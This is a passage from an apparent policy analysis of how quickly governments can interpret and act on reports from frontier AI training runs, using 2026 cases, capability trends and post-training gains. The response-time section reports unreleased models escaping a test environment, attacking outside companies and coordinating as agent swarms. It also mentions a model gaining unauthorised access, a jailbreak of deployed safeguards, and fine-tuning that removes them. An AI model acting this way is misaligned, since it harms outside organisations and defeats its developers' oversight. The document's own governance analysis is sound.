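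Outsiders can't use that trick during a run because it needs the later checkpoint. They can copy the current checkpoint, briefly train the copy to follow instructions and test it, but this uses up days of warning time. Better tools and more time to reason may raise the copy's scores further. A low score from a half-trained model is therefore much weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one.

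### How fast new models overtake old ones

The best-known measure of progress between models is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. IFP, an American think tank, puts it at roughly seven months, probably because its figure includes earlier years.

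If the horizon doubles every T months, a delay of d months multiplies it by

**2^(d/T).**

A three-month delay therefore means growth by a factor of 1.7 if the doubling time is four months, and about 1.3 if it is eight. If a model could do ten hours of work when it was measured, its successor could do 17 or 13 hours by the time officials acted. A 52-day delay, with two weeks for filing and 38 days for a response, gives factors of about 1.3 and 1.2.

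These numbers, which look modest, are averages over many tasks, and METR's measure has limits. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

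Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts built on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. In that data, the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a good objection to using the chart to forecast automated research. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker can check automatically whether a break-in worked, and models have improved most on tasks that can be checked this way.

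Whether progress has recently sped up depends partly on which models people count. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study for which Anthropic gave access to its internal data. On an index of test scores that Anthropic uses, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was that the pace had about doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gain. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

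IFP reports that Epoch's independent measurements up to August 2026 showed no speed-up. The blogger Zvi's explanation, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. The public models alone are consistent with one step up, at Claude Mythos, followed by the old pace. If he is right, a government that follows only public releases will see the change late, which is a reason to get some information from inside the companies.

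### The jump in cyberattack tests

Cyberattacks are the clearest example of officials falling behind. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on two simulated company networks that a model has to break into without help. The first, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended. No public model had got all the way through it until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

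AISI spent the next months building harder simulations. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers chose not to plant a route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute took five months to build it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the results.

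| OpenAI model | Zero Energy runs solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. It had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI describes the results as a floor and sees no evidence that the acceleration since April will slow. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year and still underestimated progress.

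Schaeffer and his co-authors would expect a pass-or-fail test to produce a score that goes from none to all between two models. To pass Zero Energy, a model had to produce the right password credential for an administrator's account, and it got no credit for getting most of the way there. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been close. The result therefore doesn't prove that the underlying skills improved suddenly, but a government relying on that score would have had no warning from the previous model.

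### From the trend to a single run

A trend across models is weak evidence of how a model changes during its own training. Each point on METR's chart is a finished model, not a checkpoint, tested after post-training and with tools. Months of improvements in algorithms, data and chips separate one model from the next.

A model's abilities also grow much faster during a run than the trend suggests, because the model starts from random parameters and, if all goes well, ends up better than the previous best model. Suppose a new model gets four times the effective compute of its predecessor and comes out six months later. If the horizon doubles every four months, the new model's horizon is 2.8 times as long. At a steady pace, a 90-day run matches the predecessor's total effective compute around day 23. If equal effective compute meant equal ability, the whole gain would have to come in the remaining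 67 days. The horizon would then double about every 45 days on average, rather than every 120 days as the trend would have led officials to expect.

This calculation is crude. A large model partway through training usually performs worse than a smaller model that has finished training on the same amount of computation, so it would probably catch up later and then improve faster. Skills that appear suddenly also don't follow an average trend. Still, adjusting an old checkpoint score by the factor of 1.3 or 1.7 is probably too small a correction.

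### Testing at multiples of effective compute

Several companies have promised to test their models each time effective compute grows by a set multiple, rather than on fixed dates. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) listed the multiples then in company policies. OpenAI would test after every doubling or after a breakthrough in algorithms, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. Companies have rewritten their safety policies since, so a government can't assume that any of these commitments still applies.

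The rule uses multiples because of the shape of the loss curve. Liu and colleagues describe the standard finding that the part of the loss which training can remove falls as a power of the amount of data. If the exponent were 0.2 (an invented value), each doubling of the data would remove about 13 percent of what remains of that part, whether the doubling takes two days early in the run or 45 days at the end. Equal multiples therefore give roughly equal steps of general improvement. Adjusting for algorithmic efficiency makes the rule work across runs too, because a company with a more efficient method reaches the next test after fewer operations.

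Measured in days, however, the intervals lengthen as the run goes on. The next table assumes a steady 90-day run, with the last test done on the finished model.

| Multiple | Last test before the end | Days of training after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Day 45 | 45 |
| 4 | Day 22–23 | About 67 |
| 6 | Day 15 | 75 |

Developers count from the last model or checkpoint they tested, so the real dates may differ. Some runs might need no test. For example, if a new model has three times the effective compute of the last one tested, a rule based only on fourfold increases doesn't require a test.

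A test on day 45 is quite informative about an ability that grows steadily, since the final doubling should add about as much as the one before it, but it may be useless for a skill that appears suddenly. In the Pythia runs, the change took less than 1 percent of training, while here the wait for the next test would be half the run.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends combining three triggers: regular dates, set increases in effective compute, and the appearance of any ability on an agreed list. She also wants the level that requires a report to be well below the level that requires a halt. This buffer works when testers can measure the parts of a dangerous ability and most of those parts appear before the full ability does. It fails if the last part appears suddenly and the earlier parts looked harmless.

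More frequent tests would help, but only up to a point. Suppose a developer tests every ten days and takes ten more to write up the results, and the government again needs 38 days to respond. In the worst case, an order takes effect 58 days after the skill appears, so it could stop a 90-day run before the end only if the skill appeared by day 32. By Barnett's definition, a checkpoint with the dangerous skill is already a dangerous model, so a test that finds the skill comes too late, and the warning has to come from an earlier sign.

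Past runs could show developers when to test. Baherwani and colleagues found when a skill appeared across 154 checkpoints by testing one in the middle, keeping the half that contained the change, and repeating, which takes about eight tests. A company could do the same with the saved checkpoints of its last model, then test more often around that stage of the next run. Liu and colleagues' finding of a stable order gives some reason to think this would work. It can't work for a skill that no earlier model has learned, because the old checkpoints can't show when it appears.

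## How long do governments take to interpret such information and act on it?

The invented government in the earlier examples needs 38 days to respond to a report. In 2026, real governments responded to several alarming developments in frontier AI, and the dates of most of their actions are known. None of these cases began with a formal report made during a training run. The best-documented one concerned a finished model, which officials can test more easily than a checkpoint, so a mid-run report would probably take longer to interpret.

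### From report to action

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that AI companies regularly send governments safety information, including descriptions of current and upcoming training runs. Independent experts from universities and civil society would advise the officials who receive it. If a report raised a national security concern, such as a new ability to attack computer systems, government specialists could call for further tests or new rules. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, as did two co-authors, so the proposal comes partly from a company that would have to report.

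The paper has no timetable, but six steps follow from the proposal:

1. The government receives the report.
2. Officials consult experts.
3. They ask the developer for more information.
4. They test the model, or ask somebody they trust to test it.
5. They decide what to do.
6. They enforce the decision.

Kolt and colleagues think that to interpret and act on such information well, a government body needs enough security to protect what it receives, technical competence, the staff and legal authority to respond, and independence. A gap in any of these can cause delay. A company may refuse to give a checkpoint to an agency that can't keep it safe, and officials without legal authority may have to negotiate every step. Kolt and colleagues discuss enforcement as a penalty for false reports, but leave open how a government would stop a run.

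### When the report comes late

In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, more than a month later. According to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, safety experts who looked into the case reportedly found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let training continue, which left the problem in the model's weights.

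If that is right, OpenAI had a warning sign from training at least 87 days before the public could read about the incident. A whole pretraining run takes about that long. The claim is second-hand, and OpenAI may have told officials privately before it told the public. But mid-run reporting would have to cover signs like this one, from a model still in training.

IFP concludes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would cover models that a company uses only internally. One trigger for reporting would be a model showing, without prompting, that it can speed up AI research.

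Companies also have reasons to delay reporting. Kolt and colleagues list damage to reputation, legal liability and the fear that competitors won't report. They warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may lead some developers to test less rigorously, and they suggest protecting companies from liability for what they report. A rule requiring checkpoint scores every few weeks would have the same problem, because a developer that expects a bad score to draw officials' attention has a reason not to run the test.

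### Seven weeks of questions and answers in Brussels

The European Union has gone furthest in turning follow-up questions into a legal procedure. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August.

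One group of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor a model after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office had judged insufficient.

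It is unclear whether the requests are legally binding. Mondaq describes such requests as binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, which are separate from its rules for the models inside them, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though the office can fine it for a misleading answer. If the same holds for models, a developer could decline to reply, and the office would need a formal decision to compel an answer.

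On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). That was 48 days after the earlier of the two dates. This includes the time the companies had to answer, and the office could probably go faster with a single urgent question to one developer. Even so, at this speed, a government that sent its questions on the first day of a 90-day run would still be reading the answers more than halfway through the run.

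If the answers don't satisfy the AI Office, it can evaluate the model itself, which requires access. In May, before the office had enforcement powers, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without agreeing on access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission hadn't decided which EU body would get it. A Commission spokesman gave no specifics when asked how it would keep such access secure. The Commission can now legally evaluate a model, but it still has to settle these practical questions before it can do so quickly.

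### The American order came before the analysis

In June the US government carried out the last step first. Claude Fable 5 is a public version of Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, with safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past those safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Soon after the launch, a partner that the government trusted found a way around them (a jailbreak). *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

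At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later Commerce let it offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

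Officials and Anthropic disagreed throughout about what the jailbreak meant. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor, known software flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same ones without a jailbreak. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "over the past two weeks" to analyse and approve Fable 5.

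Two weeks is the best available estimate of how long interpretation takes when conditions are good. It comes from a case in which the model was finished and the company had a strong commercial reason to help. A checkpoint taken during training would need extra preparation, and the two sides could disagree even more about what the model might become by the end of the run.

### The legal basis of the June order

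Commerce could act quickly because it used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter hadn't needed review by other departments either (S&P Global, 2026).

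The legal argument for the order is much weaker. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The export rules cover the "release" of technology, but people who query Fable never receive its weights or source code, and BIS has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can train their own models on a model's answers to huge numbers of questions, but Harvard Law Review finds that the existing rules favour the case against the order.

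Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. He thinks it fits remote use worst and a model's weights best, because the weights are the technology itself. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing rules did not already cover it.

The weakness made little practical difference. Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but complied the same day. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the order a week later. An emergency order that lasts less than three weeks can have most of its effect before a court examines it. A government may not even need an order. At the White House's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, though it objected that such a process shouldn't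 become the norm.

### The testing centre behind these decisions

When members of Congress asked whether BIS had analysed the risk itself, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The centre's capacity therefore limits how quickly American officials can interpret a report from a training run.

The U.S. centre for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts that at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. The centre hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings about AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

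IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184, which would bring the centre roughly level with the British one. The America First Policy Institute has suggested $50 million to $100 million. IFP considers its figure a minimum and thinks the centre's autonomy matters more than its size. It wants the centre to place staff inside the AI companies and to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. Staff who had followed a run from its start wouldn't need the developer to explain the basics when a worrying score came in. A larger budget would take longer to help, since the centre would still have to find and train people.

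Anonymous officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This might help the government act on findings sooner, and some people expect it to bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Independence is one of the four things Kolt and colleagues consider necessary. Without published reports, outside experts are also less able to correct mistaken interpretations, which weakens the second of the six steps.

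Money can't shorten some of the work. Even UK AISI, which is far better funded, needed five months to build the Zero Energy simulation. A government that receives a worrying report has to rely on the tests it already has, because building a new one would take longer than the run. Assessing agents is especially slow. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that testers have to look at every step an agent took, because checking only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way.

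### Four months to settle a review process

The June order took effect in an afternoon, but the White House needed months to agree on how it would review new models in general. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April made the subject more urgent. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the administration had been considering pre-release reviews since at least the spring.

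Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports, citing the news site Semafor, that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks each phoned him the night before or that morning. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies against Chinese competitors. Trump cancelled the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. On 2 June he signed a version that asks for access up to 30 days before release.

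That order gave several agencies 60 days to decide which models it would cover. They met the 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 10 September it had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), although OpenAI said it had already submitted GPT-6 Astra for review.

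The process took 116 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the deadline, longer than GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra or Grok 3 spent in training. Much of the delay was political, and the agencies kept to their 60 days. Officials now have a framework, so they won't have to start from nothing next time. But the framework applies to models nearly ready for release, and nothing comparable exists for a model still in training.

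### Can a government stop a training run?

The June order shut off access to models that Anthropic had already released. Neither the US government nor the EU has a law written to stop a training run.

Trump ruled out using his executive order to create mandatory licences or permits for new models. Export controls are only a partial substitute. If the Commerce Department restricted the weights of a model in training, foreign employees without permanent residence would lose access to them, while American citizens and permanent residents could keep working. This could slow a company that depends on foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein notes that it might keep out some of the people the company needs to fix the problem.

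Several bills in Congress would go further. One, the FRONTIER Act, includes a power to suspend a model's development. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as letting the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. Officials could use that power to limit the damage from a catastrophe, but not to act on a warning beforehand. Neither bill has become law.

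In the EU, the difficulty is that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu argues that duties such as safety testing and incident reporting may therefore not apply to a model still in development. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and legal experts disagree about the summer's incidents. The Commission might therefore learn from a developer's notice that a very large run was under way and still have no clear authority to halt it.

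US state laws have begun to cover training to a limited extent. Illinois's law, for example, lists development among the activities it covers, but the main disclosure duties there and in California still apply when a company deploys a model.

Officials can still put pressure on a developer during a run through their power over the release. Kessler told the committee that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the voluntary reviews. A developer that expects the government to block its finished model has a strong reason to pause training when officials ask. This may be the most effective way the US government now has to influence a run, and it is also the one critics object to most.

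### The objection to discretionary power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the US government now has wide power over AI companies and almost no rules for using it. Officials don't have to show that a company has crossed a set threshold, publish their reasons or offer an appeal. They could call a model dangerous to punish a company whose products they consider politically biased, and the public would be unable to check the claim. Cato's commentary also cites Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who helps lead the White House's AI task force. He has said the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that doesn't "cooperate".

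Companies can go to court, so Cato overstates the case when it suggests they can't. Legion Legaltech's lawsuit challenged the June order, and Anthropic has sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. But these cases move much more slowly than the orders. Commerce's letter to Anthropic gave no details of its concern, and the company says it received evidence only verbally.

The objection is stronger for a model still in training. Outsiders could try Fable 5 until Anthropic switched it off, and researchers could compare it with GPT-5.5. Only the developer and the government would have access to a training checkpoint, so nobody else could judge whether an order to stop was justified. A rival, or an official with a grudge, could exploit this secrecy.

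Fixed criteria would reduce the danger of abuse. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set "meaningful standards and a defined process", and Anthropic has called for a power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, though its proposal wouldn't cover a training run. But legislators would have to define in advance what makes a half-trained model dangerous, and researchers have yet to track dangerous skills through training. Kessler resisted the idea for a different reason, telling the committee that more regulation doesn't mean more national security.

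### What fits into 35 to 80 days

The 100-day run described earlier has 80 days left when it crosses the threshold. It has 66 left after a filing two weeks later, and about 35 on average if reports are quarterly. The next table compares the 35-day and 80-day periods with the time real responses took.

| Response in 2026 | Time taken | Within 35 days? | Within 80 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 after the order | Hours | Yes | Yes |
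| Commerce analyses Fable 5 with Anthropic's help | About 2 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| The EU sends questions and reads the replies | At least 48 days | No | Yes, with 32 days or fewer left |
| US agencies write the review framework | 60 days | No | Yes, with 20 days left |
| The whole US process, from Mythos Preview to the framework | 116 days | No | No |

If officials asked questions at the European speed and then did an analysis at the American speed, they would use at least 62 of the 66 days that remain after a two-week filing. They would have four days or fewer to decide and put an order into effect. To gain time, a government would have to test the model while it waits for answers, which requires early access to a checkpoint and enough staff for both jobs.

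Governments have ample time to alert defenders during a training run. Anthropic gave its partners early access to Mythos Preview so they could strengthen their systems. With a mid-run report, officials could warn hospitals, banks and software companies even earlier. Trump's June order also created a clearinghouse, run by the Treasury Department, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Officials wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous before sending a warning, and a false alarm would cause defenders some unnecessary work. Warnings are best suited to cyberattacks, because defenders can often fix a software flaw within days but have no equally quick fix for a new biological weapon.

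Officials could also ask the developer to tighten security by letting fewer people handle checkpoints, watching more closely for theft and keeping the model away from the open internet. The developer can take most of these measures within days and undo them later. They would have been worth taking in the OpenAI case, where the models got out of their test environment.

Officials can request more tests within a day and, judging by the June evidence, might have a first answer in two to three weeks. That fits within a 35-day period if the right tests already exist and the developer cooperates, but it may not if the report arrives late in the run or testers need time to prepare the checkpoint.

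New legislation, court rulings, a larger testing centre and a new simulation on the scale of Zero Energy all take too long to help with the run that prompted them. A formal European evaluation might finish within 80 days if the developer cooperated at every stage, but nobody has completed one yet.

An order to halt the run falls in between. Commerce was able to do something similar in June because it acted before it had finished analysing the model. A government with the legal power could halt a training run in the same way, and the developer could save a checkpoint and resume from it if the alarm proved false. A mistaken halt would leave tens of thousands of chips idle for two or three weeks, at great expense. But if officials waited for the analysis before giving the order, a report that arrived with 35 days left would leave them about 20 days to decide and make the order take effect. The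 hypothetical government needs 28 days for those two steps.

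## How much of the danger appears only after the main training run?

Even if officials receive a checkpoint report with 80 days of pretraining left, read it correctly and have a halt order ready, they could be examining the model too early. Hardly anybody uses a model straight out of pretraining. The developer first puts it through post-training, connects it to tools and gives it time to reason. Customers and outsiders can then extend it in ways the developer never tested. If most of the danger comes from those later steps, a pretraining report describes a model that isn't dangerous yet.

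The force of this objection depends on how much ability each later step adds and on who carries it out.

### Better prompts and tools

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure such steps in a common unit. They reviewed more than a dozen techniques and asked how much extra training compute would have bought the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with C operations reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a plain model of the same family would need C′ operations to reach that score. The technique's compute-equivalent gain is then

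**C′/C.**

These estimates use scores from published papers rather than new experiments, so they are often only lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the fine-tuning improved the model as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

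| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use several tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT: fine-tuning to use a web browser | More than 13 on question answering | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought: a prompt to think step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
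| Agent software that plans, acts and learns from mistakes | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | More than 67 on hard maths, about 5 on easier tests | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT: training on human examples and ratings | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

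Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training run. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for GPT-4's training at about $50 million, so 1 percent would be $500,000 and 0.01 percent would be $5,000. Far more people can afford those sums than a frontier training run.

The multipliers are rough, and some mean less than they seem to. A technique can have a huge multiplier on a test where extra training compute barely helps. Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple curve to Minerva's results and estimated a multiplier of 1.2 million on one maths test for majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer. They found some of these estimates implausibly high. InstructGPT's very large multiplier was measured on the same thing its training rewarded.

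Many of the techniques also worked only once a model was large enough. Pretraining limits what later steps can add, so officials can learn something about a model's potential from a pretraining report even when the model can't yet do much.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Most of those gains were specific to one kind of task. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first "reasoning model", which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. o1's gains over its predecessor were much broader.

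Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the compute-equivalent measure to o1 and its successors. Epoch fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for earlier OpenAI models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On doctoral-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Results for Anthropic's models were similar, with a central estimate of around 10 times and a range of 1 to 100. Epoch thinks the reasoning models most likely took less than 20 percent more compute to train than the models they were built from.

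Models showed essentially no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch looked at. They improved most in maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and little at writing fiction or guessing where somebody took a photo. Hacking is more like maths and programming.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gain comes from the training and how much from the extra thinking. Epoch compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor, with and without extended thinking, and attributed roughly equal shares to each. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses the same data and concludes that most of the gain came from longer reasoning. The two estimates differ partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor even without extended thinking. Epoch's method credits the gain from that extra text to training, while Ord compares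 the models at equal length. But Ord agrees that reinforcement learning is what lets a model make good use of long reasoning.

Ord, who works at the University of Oxford, also compared the gains from run-time compute with those from reinforcement learning. On many tests, raising a model's score from about 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times as much run-time compute or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He guesses that matching the jump from one early GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining, would take 1,000 times more run-time compute or a million times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that Ord's data on reinforcement learning are thin and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since. It also points out that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it could not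 do before with any amount of run-time compute.

A checkpoint's test score therefore depends heavily on how long the testers let it think. By Ord's rule, a model that solves 20 percent of a set of problems might solve about 50 percent with ten times the compute and 80 percent with a hundred times. A government that sees only one score, measured with a modest compute budget, could badly underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model. Developers could report scores at several budgets, and officials could use them to estimate performance at larger ones.

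Many models stop improving at some point as they are given more inference compute, so the trend shouldn't be extended indefinitely. In an earlier paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute without substantial further research.

### Many agents at once

Developers and customers can also run many copies of a model as a team. The Chinese company Moonshot sells such teams under its Kimi brand. It recommends them for work that splits into parallel parts, such as broad research, and describes a model that creates 100 agents to search at the same time.

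*Agent swarm*, a guide from Doubleword, which sells access to AI models, reports Moonshot's own finding that a team of agents scored 17.8 points higher than a single agent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and responded 4.5 times faster. In Doubleword's own trial, a single agent used 27.7 million tokens to cover about 7 percent of a collection of files, while a team covered the whole collection with 5.6 million. These are sellers' figures for tasks that suit teams, so they provide little evidence about tasks whose steps must be done in order.

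*Agent swarm model economics*, from the coding tool company Cursor, offers an explanation. One agent only plans and each of the others does one narrow job, so no agent has to keep both the big picture and the details in its limited working memory.

If a model learns teamwork in training, testers can look for it during training. Moonshot trained its model to divide up and delegate work. However, Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* explains that the software that starts the agents, keeps them separate and combines their results lies outside the model's weights. Doubleword wrote its own version, which also works with other models. A developer that tested one agent at a time could easily miss what a customer's hundred agents would do together.

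The attack on Hugging Face in July is a more worrying case. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a speculative essay, suggests that training many agents together may explain how well 1,200 of them cooperated through a message board. If that is right, tests on groups of agents during post-training might have revealed their tendency to cooperate earlier.

### Fine-tuning and copying by other people

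Anybody who has a model's weights can train it further. Davidson and colleagues found that this can add a narrow skill cheaply. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that fine-tuning also strips out the safeguards inside a model, though checks on the platform that serves it to customers can survive. If the weights are public or stolen, there may be no such platform.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, using only the larger model's answers. This makes the larger model's skills cheaper to run and harder to contain. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a small model that researchers trained on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests, although ChatGPT had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train. Distillation can't improve the best existing model, because it needs a better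 model to imitate.

Distillation is one of several reasons later developers can catch up with smaller runs. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, which also published Barnett's paper, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a level of ability halves every two months. The estimate rests partly on weights chosen by judgement, and Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. An ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would need less than the EU's 10²⁵ threshold after about seven months at MIRI's rate, or about two years at the slowest rate in Barnett's range.

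A copy that stays below the threshold may never trigger its own report, but a report from the original run would warn officials about the copies long before they exist. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Even a six-month delay is several times the 38 days that the hypothetical government needs to respond.

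### When the smaller run makes the better model

These gains weaken the connection between a run's size and the danger of the finished model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes the clearest example. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models let them cut pretraining compute about tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with the older methods.

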